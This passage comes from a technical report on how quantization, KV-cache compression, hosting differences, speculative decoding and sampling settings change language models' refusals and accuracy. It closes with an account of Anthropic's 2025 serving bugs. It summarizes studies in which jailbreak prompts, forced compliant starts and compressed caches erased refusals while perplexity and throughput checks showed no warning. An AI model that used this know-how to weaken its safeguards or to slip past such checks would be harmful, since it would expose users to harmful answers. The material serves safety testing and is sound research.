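| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | -68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | -61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | -55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | -0.8 | -22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | -0.3 | -12.3 |

Q8_0 and Q4_K_M, 8-bit and 4-bit formats from llama.cpp, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in every model, as labeled by an AI judge. The 2-bit format Q2_K changed it by up to 16 points. Kadadekar also tested truthfulness and social bias, and found no link between quality and safety that held across models. For each of the 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

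Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of three small chat models in two situations. With a "forced start", the software wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request, and the model continued it. With a "free start", the model received a jailbreak prompt, written to get around its rules, and began the answer itself.

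| Change in the 4-bit version (points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful continuations, forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | -1.6 |
| Compliance with jailbreaks, free start | -2.3 | -10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall were statistically significant. The size of the rise is uncertain because the table uses labels from an AI judge that missed many harmful answers. Kaya read a sample and estimated the rise at 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The 4-bit Llama model's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the fall doesn't mean that the model had become better at recognizing harm.

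Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would cause a similar shift. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise, shifted individual copies in both directions, but the average shift was close to zero in both models. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the direction of the estimated shift, just as it would turn the loss of 0.35 in the dot product above into a gain of 0.35. The pattern of errors therefore seems to matter more than their size, although the evidence is weaker for Llama, where the shuffled copies alone averaged about half the real shift.

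A copy of Llama with errors half the size of the real ones predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original, but it complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 percentage points less often. A developer who checks only text prediction would probably miss that change.

This dependence on the pattern of errors may explain why audits have produced different results. Kadadekar found that refusals fell by 22.7 points in an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B, but Kaya found no significant change in an AWQ copy of the same model. The two studies used different prompts and different copies, and each copy has its own rounding errors. In both studies, Q4_K_M and 8-bit weights caused little net change. Neither study covers models as large as those behind the main commercial chatbots.

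### Flips that cancel in the average

An unchanged refusal rate can hide many changed answers. If a prompts switch from refusal to compliance and b prompts switch the other way, out of n prompts in total, then

change in the average = (a - b) / n

share of answers that changed = (a + b) / n

Llama's forced-start result is an extreme case. The label changed on 104 of the 562 prompts (18.5%), but 52 changed in each direction, so the average stayed the same. A developer who compared only the averages would conclude that quantization had done nothing, even though 52 prompts newly produced harmful content.

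With 8-bit weights, labels changed on 3% to 10% of forced-start prompts, depending on the model, but no net change was statistically significant. Counting every changed label as damage would therefore overstate the harm. Kaya attributes these changes to answers already close to the boundary between refusing and complying, and so measures the net shift on the same prompts and compares it with the shift from an 8-bit copy.

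### Rounding the KV cache

An operator can change which requests a model refuses by compressing its KV cache, even if the weights stay at full precision. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, compressed the caches of eleven open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and measured the share of refusals under a 16-bit cache that turned into compliance.

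The results varied widely between models of similar size. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals and Mistral-7B lost 15.2%. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits, and Llama-3.1 lost 1.7% at 3 bits and 58.1% at 2 bits. Larger models could lose refusals too. Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4% at 2 bits, but Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, lost few at 4 bits.

Ordinary quality checks missed some of these failures. For example, Mistral-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3% at 4 bits. Llama's perplexity rose sharply at 3 bits, but the model still refused nearly all the requests it had refused before.

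Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to which of a model's internal numbers its refusals depend on. Each token's keys and values are lists of numbers. The positions in these lists are called channels, and a few channels hold much larger values than the rest. When all channels share one step size, the large values make it too coarse to represent the small ones accurately. A model whose refusals depend on small channels therefore loses information it needs to refuse, and giving each channel its own step size can restore it. Sharing each step size among fewer numbers helps much less when refusal depends on the large channels. Fixes chosen to suit each model recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals.

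Most of these tests simulated the rounding, but the problem also appeared in vLLM with an 8-bit floating-point cache. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with a format that keeps 2 bits for the digits, and 7.1% with one that keeps 3. With simulated 8-bit rounding on an evenly spaced grid, it lost only 0.2%, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine the effect.

The measure ignores prompts that switched from compliance to refusal, so it can't show the net effect. At 2 bits, some models got worse at both refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones. Yi-9B lost much of its ability to tell the two apart. It complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused, and its refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

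### One model, many hosts

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can serve them. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 hosts on one platform in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. They estimated that switching between hosts could cut the cost of using Qwen3-32B by 37.8% compared with buying directly from its developer. Their data covered price, speed and compatibility, so they don't show whether the cheaper answers were as good.

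In August 2025, Artificial Analysis showed how much answers could differ between hosts of gpt-oss-120b. It gave each host the 2025 AIME, a set of 30 mathematics problems, 32 times with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores on August 15 and again on August 20, after several hosts had made repairs.

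| Host | August 15 | August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

A score of 93.3% means 28 correct answers and 80.0% means 24. CompactifAI's very low score is a special case because the company sells heavily compressed versions of models. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure's result came from an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. After Microsoft updated vLLM, Azure's score rose to match the leaders.

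Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a broader comparison in August 2026. The company runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference, then gives each host the same tests of tool use, hard academic questions and long documents. A score of 100% means the host matches the reference. The range of scores across hosts depends heavily on the model.

| Model | Lowest host | Highest host |
|---|---|---|
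| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78% | 104% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 102% |

The Kimi figures, from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)*, show almost no difference between hosts, and most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro also matched the reference within statistical error. The gpt-oss figures come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Amazon has the highest score there but was near the bottom in August 2025, so a host's ranking can go out of date quickly.

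None of these tests measures refusals, so a host could score 100% and still serve a copy that refuses fewer harmful requests, as some of Kadadekar's quantized models did.

### Why the hosts differ

Numerical precision doesn't explain the widest gap in scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max)*, two hosts, Nebius and DeepInfra, advertise the model in a 4-bit format. Against an 8-bit reference, Nebius scored 100% and DeepInfra 73%. DeepInfra's lower score must have some cause besides the nominal number of bits, such as a different quantization method or another setting.

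Output limits had a large effect on GLM-5.2. Some hosts cut the model off before it finished reasoning, and the strictest scored half the reference score or less on the academic questions. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b limited how much text the model could read, which cut off the documents in the long-context test. A poor long-context score can therefore mean that the model never received the whole text, even if a compressed cache would have handled it well.

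Hosts can also reduce a model's reasoning without announcing it. Artificial Analysis found that some gpt-oss hosts produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same requested effort. The lowest-scoring hosts of both gpt-oss and GLM-5.2 generated roughly half as many output tokens as the reference. A user who tracks output length might therefore notice the problem before noticing a drop in accuracy.

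A wrong chat template changes the model's input. For example, if the template omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Templates also describe the available tools in a format the model learned in training. Willison notes that small mistakes in templates can have unpredictable effects that are hard to diagnose. OpenAI added a test to its gpt-oss code that lets hosts check their tool-calling templates.

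Even with the right template, the server can mishandle the model's output. A model calls a tool by writing text, such as a function's name and its inputs between special markers. Software called a parser then finds that text and converts it into a structured request that the user's application can run. If the parser is written for different markers, the application receives no usable request, even though the model wrote a correct one. On one tool-use test, the reference for gpt-oss-120b scored 37%, but some hosts scored only 22%. Artificial Analysis links the lower scores to how those hosts parse and format tool calls.

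Moonshot AI built a test to compare hosts of its Kimi K2 model after seeing large differences between them. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes the test, which sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service, including whether the model called a tool and what the call contained. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives Moonshot's baseline as 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 responses, all in the correct format. An engineer found tool calling broken when first running Kimi K2 on vLLM, even though the weights were Moonshot's own.

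When users reported odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI traced a significant portion of the cases to wrong decoding settings. The company then enforced a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in its own API, but found that differences between its service and other hosts were still widespread. Its current test suite checks the settings first, so that a wrong temperature isn't mistaken for a fault in the cache or the parser.

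### Speculative decoding

Hosts also speed up models with speculative decoding, which in theory leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. A small draft model predicts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. The chip reads the large model's weights once for the whole group instead of once per token, which saves time when some predictions are right.

If the draft model gives a guessed token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the server accepts the guess with probability min(1, p/q). If it rejects the guess, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference.

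For example, suppose the large model gives "Sure" a probability of 70% and "Sorry" 30%, while the draft model gives each 50%. The server accepts every guess of "Sure", which makes up 50% of all guesses. It accepts 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the guesses of "Sorry", which is 30% of all guesses. It rejects the remaining 20% and replaces them all with "Sure", the only token with a higher probability under the large model than under the draft model. The totals are 70% and 30%, the same as the large model's probabilities. In general, if a token has probability p under the large model and q under the draft model, accepted guesses give it a probability of min(p, q), and replacements add whatever is missing to reach p. A poor draft model makes the service slower but doesn't change the distribution.

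This proof assumes exact arithmetic and a faithful implementation. Checking several tokens at once can change the order in which kernels add numbers, so near ties between tokens can flip, as they do with batching. The server must also apply the user's temperature and top-p before it compares probabilities, or it will sample from the wrong distribution. An operator can gain more speed by accepting any guess to which the large model assigns a high enough probability, but then the proof no longer applies.

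The guarantee also covers only the version of the large model that the host runs. Xu and colleagues used Qwen to check the guesses and reduced its KV cache to 4 bits. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero because the checking step reproduced the behavior of the model damaged by this change. The server still accepted 23.5% of the guesses and produced 17 tokens per second. Both figures were within plausible operating ranges, so an operator watching them would have had no warning.

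## Temperature, top-p and random seeds

Sampling settings determine how often a model gives its less likely answers. A safety tester therefore has to choose these settings as well as prompts, and decide how many answers to collect for each prompt.

### Why tests miss rare answers

If a model gives a particular answer with probability p each time it receives a prompt, the chance of seeing that answer at least once in n independent tries is

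1 - (1 - p)^n

If a model produces a certain output with probability p on each try, the chance that it never appears in n independent tries is (1 - p)^n. Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request 0.1% of the time. In 100 test runs, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is 1 - 0.999^100, or 9.5%, so the tester will most likely see only refusals. If users then send the same request a million times, the model will comply about 1,000 times. The tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching the behavior.

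Runs are independent only if each one uses a different seed. With the same seed, 100 runs tend to repeat one answer, so the tester learns little more than from a single run.

Temperature changes p itself. If a model chooses between two first tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure", and the logit of "Sorry" is higher by 6, the temperature formula gives these results.

| Temperature | Chance of "Sure" in one answer | Chance of at least one "Sure" in 100 answers | Expected number in a million answers |
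|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0006% | 0.06% | 6 |
| 0.7 | 0.019% | 1.9% | 189 |
| 1 | 0.25% | 21.9% | 2,473 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 99.2% | 47,426 |

Top-p can reduce the chance of "Sure" to exactly zero. At a temperature of 2, "Sorry" has a probability of 95.3%. With a top-p of 0.95, the sampler keeps only "Sorry", so "Sure" never appears, but with a top-p of 0.99 it keeps both. A tester and an operator who use the same temperature but different top-p values can therefore see different behavior. The example exaggerates how much top-p controls the response, because a real model can also switch between refusing and complying at any later token.

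Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful output greedy decoding misses. They gave five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. For each request, they collected one greedy answer and 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1. A judge model then scored every answer for harm.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
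|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe under greedy decoding but differ by 10 points after repeated sampling. With this many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never produced a harmful one. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so a constant false-alarm rate can't explain the 74.0% for Llama.

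Few developers can generate 10,000 answers per prompt, so Angell and colleagues also tested importance sampling, which needs fewer. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the copy gives it 10% of the time. In 500 samples, the copy produces it about 50 times. Each appearance counts as 0.001, so the total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct 0.01%. With 500 samples from the original, the tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing the answer. On their benchmarks, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

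A precise estimate for one wording is still little help in predicting others. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) approach this problem by estimating the probability of a bad answer for each of many queries. The highest probability rises predictably as the number of queries grows. They used this pattern to forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

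### Refusals under 20 sampling settings

In safety tests with far fewer samples, the verdict on a prompt can still depend on the seed. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026; first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures, with top-k and top-p off, for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Larsen counted a prompt as flipped if its answers did not all get the same label.

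| Model | Flipped across seeds, temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | Flipped anywhere in the 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The compliance rate did not rise with the number of flips, and it was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1. Larsen suggests that the models may have become less coherent at that setting and failed to give usable help, which would not make them meaningfully safer.

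Many flips were also less serious than a switch from refusal to compliance. On average, 24.9% of prompts flipped under the three labels. That figure fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, and to 17.8% when they were counted as compliance.

The judge caused some of the flips. Larsen looked for prompts where a model's five greedy answers were identical, so any difference in labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. If it were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts for Qwen, it would flip about 51 of them, compared with the 81 flips Larsen counted for Qwen at temperature zero. The flip rates at temperature zero therefore combine judge noise with the rounding differences that affect greedy decoding. The rise in Llama's flip rate from 5.1% to 23.6% is better evidence of a temperature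 effect, since the judge was much more consistent on Llama's answers.

Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers of two of the models. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers, and counting only those answers lowered the average flip rate for the two models from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the whole difference as judge noise, because the borderline answers that the judges disagree on may also be the ones where the model's behavior really varies.

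Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. The models' training may leave it unclear whether reproducing a copyrighted passage counts as harm. The overall flip rates overstate how often answers to requests for dangerous help flipped, although the hacking figure is still high.

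Larsen then asked how many answers a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the 70B model as judge, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. Three answers raised this to 95.1% and ten to 97.8%. At a fixed temperature, a single answer matched the majority label across five seeds 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. These figures slightly overstate agreement because the reference majority includes the answers being tested.

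A majority label is also a poor guide to rare harm. If a model complies in 3 of 20 answers, the majority label is "refusal", and collecting more answers only makes that label more certain. A tester concerned about occasional harmful answers should report how often they occur. In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 prompt-model combinations produced at least one compliant answer. For half of those, a user who kept asking could expect compliance within about two tries.

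### The judge has a temperature too

Researchers often test a model's safeguards by measuring the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer when a given method is used to evade the model's rules. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm measured how this rate depends on temperature, using five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Raising the tested model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Raising the temperature of the model that judged the answers from 0 to 1 lowered the rate by 15 to 54 points.

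The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, came from a strict version of the test that required ten harmful verdicts in a row. This requirement magnifies small inconsistencies. A judge that labels an answer harmful 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. With the judge at temperature zero, repeated verdicts always agreed. The evaluation set had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved a single run's rate by 10 points, and the exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain.

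Monteuuis and colleagues say that papers rarely report the judge's temperature, so two papers can publish different rates for the same method and model without any real difference in safety. They consider the tested model's temperature less important to report because the ranking of the methods stayed the same. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but an 18-point change still matters to a developer who wants to know how often a safeguard fails.

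### Keeping refusals at high temperature

Users who want varied text, such as fiction writers, may prefer high temperatures, but these can weaken refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. At a temperature of 2, the models still refused in 91.9% of cases where they had refused under greedy decoding. In ten tries per prompt, they gave at least one coherent answer other than a refusal to between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model.

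Their remedy lets greedy decoding decide whether to refuse and uses high temperature for everything else. The server works in four steps:

1. It processes the prompt and starts a greedy answer.
2. After each token, it compares the text with a list of the model's usual refusal openings, such as "I'm sorry, but I".
3. If the text stops matching every opening on the list, the server discards it and samples a new answer at the requested temperature.
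4. If the text keeps matching, the server finishes the greedy answer and returns it as the refusal.

The check is usually short because most refusals start the same way. On one set of harmful prompts, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". The server also reuses the prompt's KV cache when it samples. Because it discards the greedy text, the new answer comes from exactly the same distribution as ordinary sampling.

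With this method, the share of refusals preserved rose from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts that got a coherent non-refusal in ten tries fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. For prompts that the model didn't refuse, the median response time rose by 2.2% to 4.3%. Writing out a full greedy answer first would have nearly doubled that time. A variant that predicts the refusal from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, and often skips the greedy check, added at most 0.5%.

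Howard and colleagues also tried separate classifiers that screen each prompt for harm. Some preserved about as many refusals as refusal-gated decoding, but they applied greedy decoding to many prompts that the model would have answered, up to 77% on one test set. Refusal-gated decoding kept ordinary sampling for at least 98.1% of such prompts.

The method misses refusals with unusual wording. For Qwen2.5-7B, the server failed to recognize 20.3% of greedy refusals and sampled a new answer instead. Most of those new answers were also refusals, so the model lost only 4.3% of its refusals overall. The method also can't correct the model's mistakes about which requests to refuse. If greedy decoding complies with a harmful request, the server samples an answer as usual, and if greedy decoding refuses a harmless one, the server returns that refusal. Rounding differences could still change the output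 when a refusal and another answer are nearly tied.

### Which temperature a safety test should use

Testers often use temperature zero because it makes results easier to repeat. A developer checking whether a new kernel or number format has changed a model's refusals doesn't want random sampling to add other differences. Testing at temperature zero, or greedy decoding, also requires fewer samples. In Larsen's test of Llama 3.1 8B, one greedy answer agreed with the verdict at temperature zero 98.7% of the time, while three answers at temperature 1 agreed with the verdict at that temperature 94.8% of the time.

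Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Low Temperature Evaluations*, argue that low-temperature tests can mislead because users use the model at other settings. They gave six models a scenario where an insider asks for financial advice that would break insider trading laws. DeepSeek and Qwen models gave such advice in about 3% to 5% of runs at temperature zero and about 30% to 50% at 0.7. Much of the rise came below 0.3, which many developers would consider low. A Mistral model often gave the illegal advice at temperature zero and did so less often as the temperature rose. Claude and GPT models almost never gave it at any temperature.

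The Mistral result means that testers can't rely on high temperature alone to reveal the worst case. Henselmans and Prinzhorn recommend testing across the full range of temperatures that applications use. Their evidence comes from a single scenario, so it can't show how common such large shifts are. Compliance did not rise with temperature in the same way in Larsen's much broader set of prompts, but the two studies used different models and kinds of request.

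A tester can get repeatable answers at any temperature by fixing the seeds and using a serving engine's deterministic mode, which weakens the case for temperature zero. The remaining advantage of temperature zero, or greedy decoding, is that it needs fewer answers. It is therefore a sensible choice for checking whether two versions of a serving stack differ, though it can miss changes in the less likely answers. To estimate how often users will get harmful answers, a tester needs the temperature and top-p that users will get, many seeds, and enough answers to detect the rate that matters. The judge can run at temperature zero in both kinds of test, since the tester learns nothing about the model from the judge's randomness.

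### What users can still set

Testers can no longer control the sampling settings on many recent commercial models. Google has deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and all later Gemini models. Those two models ignore the settings, and future model generations will return an error. For other models on its cloud service, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* recommends starting at a temperature of 1.0 and describes answers at a temperature of zero as mostly deterministic.

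Anthropic's models differ in whether they accept non-default values for the three settings. Anthropic returns an error if a user changes any of them on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. LiteLLM, a company whose software connects applications to many providers, documents the same behavior for temperature and top-p on Claude Fable 5.1. Willison notes that Claude Sonnet 5 dropped support for all three. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), code that sets them can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October. The older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default values, but its answers may then lack the watermark Anthropic uses to mark AI-generated text.

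Whether an OpenAI model accepts temperature and top-p settings can depend on whether it reasons before it replies. GPT-5 mini supports only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message a user posted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum. In another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user's table lists GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p when reasoning effort is "none", which is its default. People who run open models on their own machines can still set all the sampling parameters.

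A setting that the provider ignores is worse for a tester than one that causes an error, because an error stops the script. A script that requests temperature zero from Gemini 3.6 Flash runs normally, so the tester may record sampled answers as greedy ones and compare them with greedy results from an older model. Where the provider fixes the temperature, the tester has to repeat each prompt to learn how the answers vary, and can't tell from the request alone if the provider later changes the value.

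## Routing and sampling bugs in Claude's 2025 quality decline

In August and early September 2025, two faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude models pick wrong tokens, and a third sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose. Nearly everything known about these faults comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, 2025, because only the company has the server records.

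### How the faults overlapped

Some users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in user feedback. They became more frequent and persistent toward the end of the month, and the company investigated and found three separate bugs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Anthropic finds that its code for Google's TPU chips sometimes drops the likeliest token at temperature zero, and adds a workaround |
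| August 5, 2025 | The router starts sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers |
| August 12 | The routing error starts on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models |
| August 25 | Anthropic deploys a faulty configuration to its TPU servers |
| August 25 or 26 | Anthropic deploys new sampling code without the December workaround |
| August 27 | The routing error starts on Vertex AI, Google's equivalent of Bedrock |
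| August 28 | The faulty configuration stops affecting Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 |
| August 29 | A load-balancing change sends more requests to the wrong servers |
| August 31 | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| September 2 | Anthropic removes the faulty TPU configuration, ending the problem for Sonnet 4 |
| September 4 | Anthropic starts deploying the routing fix and withdraws the new sampling code from Claude Haiku 3.5 |
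| September 12 | Anthropic withdraws the new sampling code from Claude Opus 3 |
| September 16 | The routing fix is complete on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI |
| September 18 | The routing fix is complete on Bedrock |

Some dates are uncertain by a day. Anthropic gives both August 25 and August 26 for the new sampling code, and an earlier notice on its status page dated the end of that fault to September 5 instead of September 4.

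Sonnet 4 was the most affected model. From August 25 to September 2, its users could encounter the routing error, the faulty TPU configuration, and possibly the new sampling code. Some users could therefore report different symptoms with different causes, while others saw nothing wrong.

### Requests on the wrong servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. In August 2025, Anthropic was extending Sonnet 4's window from 200,000 tokens to 1 million and set up separate servers for the longer window. The routing error sent some short requests to those servers.

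On the two cloud platforms, misrouting began within a day of the longer context window's launch. Bedrock offered the window from August 12, according to AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4 in Amazon Bedrock Expanded Context Window* (2025), and misrouting started there the same day. Vertex AI offered it from August 26, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025), and misrouting started there the next day.

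For more than three weeks, the error affected only a small share of requests. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, the rules that spread requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. Two days later, the share of affected requests peaked at 16%, 20 times the original level.

These percentages understate the harm to some users because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. Sticky routing is useful because a server that has already processed a conversation may still hold its KV cache, but it also concentrates the effects of a routing error on fewer people.

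Suppose 1,000 users each send 50 messages in one conversation, and 400 of the 50,000 messages (0.8%) go to the wrong servers. If the router chose a server independently for each message, about 331 users would get at least one answer from a wrong server, and hardly anyone would get more than three. If every conversation stayed on its first server, 8 users would get all 50 answers from a wrong server and the other 992 would get none. Anthropic's system was somewhere between these extremes.

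About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message routed to the wrong type of server. Anthropic did not publish how many messages were misrouted per user. In the Hacker News thread *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a commenter called extr argued that one degraded message is "basically nothing" and that the bugs were less common than angry posts had suggested. Another, ispeaknumbers, replied that 30% of users was a huge number and pointed to the sticky routing. The 30% figure cannot settle the argument because it doesn't distinguish users with one misrouted message from users with a hundred, though sticky routing makes it likely that many had more than one.

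Anthropic also did not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short prompts. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guessed that the servers ran a differently trained version of the model. A commenter in the Hacker News thread suggested instead that the servers compressed or discarded parts of the KV cache, or let each token draw on only some of the earlier text. The cause could also be position rescaling. Some open models handle long texts by rescaling the numbers that mark each token's position, and serving engines often apply the same rescaling to short texts, which can make those answers worse.

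How to classify the fault depends on which explanation is correct. If the servers differed only in their settings, the same weights gave worse answers because of a different configuration. But if Kellogg is right, misrouted users got answers from a different set of weights under the same model name, even though nobody had altered either file. Anthropic writes only that it had configured the servers for the longer context window.

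### Improbable tokens on TPUs

The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear in that context. The answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

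Suppose a Thai token should have a probability of one in a million at some point in an English answer. If a fault raises its logit by 14, softmax multiplies its odds by e^14, or about 1.2 million, and its probability becomes about 55%. Ordinary rounding differences are far too small to do this. Top-p sampling would normally remove such an unlikely token, but it relies on the probabilities it receives, so it would keep a token with a false probability of 55%.

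Anthropic had told users about part of this problem before it understood the whole. In an August 29 notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), it said that the quality of Opus 4.1 had declined from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 UTC on August 28. It attributed the decline to an update to the software that runs the models and listed the symptoms as lower intelligence, malformed answers and trouble with tool calls in Claude Code. The September report gives the same dates for the token fault on Opus 4.1.

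According to the notice, Anthropic was still withdrawing the update from Opus 4 on August 29, but the September report gives August 28 as the date the problem ended on that model. Sonnet 4 kept the faulty configuration until September 2, five days after the problem ended on Opus 4.1. After removing it, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The company did not publish the share of requests affected or describe what the optimization did.

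### The workaround that hid a compiler bug

The third fault, which had the longest history, involved the code that chooses each token and the compiler that translates that code into chip instructions.

Claude usually samples with a top-p of 0.99 or 0.999. To apply top-p, the server must rank the tokens by probability. The models are too large for a single chip, so Anthropic spreads each one, and its token probabilities, across dozens or more. Ranking the probabilities requires the chips to exchange data, which takes time.

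In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in number formats. Claude's models compute token probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor is built for fp32, so the XLA compiler may convert some operations to fp32 to make the program faster. The setting that permits this, xla_allow_excess_precision, is on by default.

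As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most likely token were using different numbers. For example, according to a tutorial from PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, 1.00390625 is exact in fp32 but becomes 1 in bf16. Suppose the best token has this score and the runner-up has a score of 1. One operation computes the maximum in fp32 and gets 1.00390625. A second operation reads the scores in bf16 and keeps only tokens that reach that maximum. Both tokens now have a score of 1, so both are dropped, including the best one. This example is simplified, but it shows how two operations that are each correct can fail when combined.

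On August 11, 2025, engineers merged a small test program that reproduced the December problem. It showed that the compiler was behaving as its setting allowed. The engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and to treat tokens near the top-p cutoff more accurately. Believing they had fixed the cause, they also removed the workaround.

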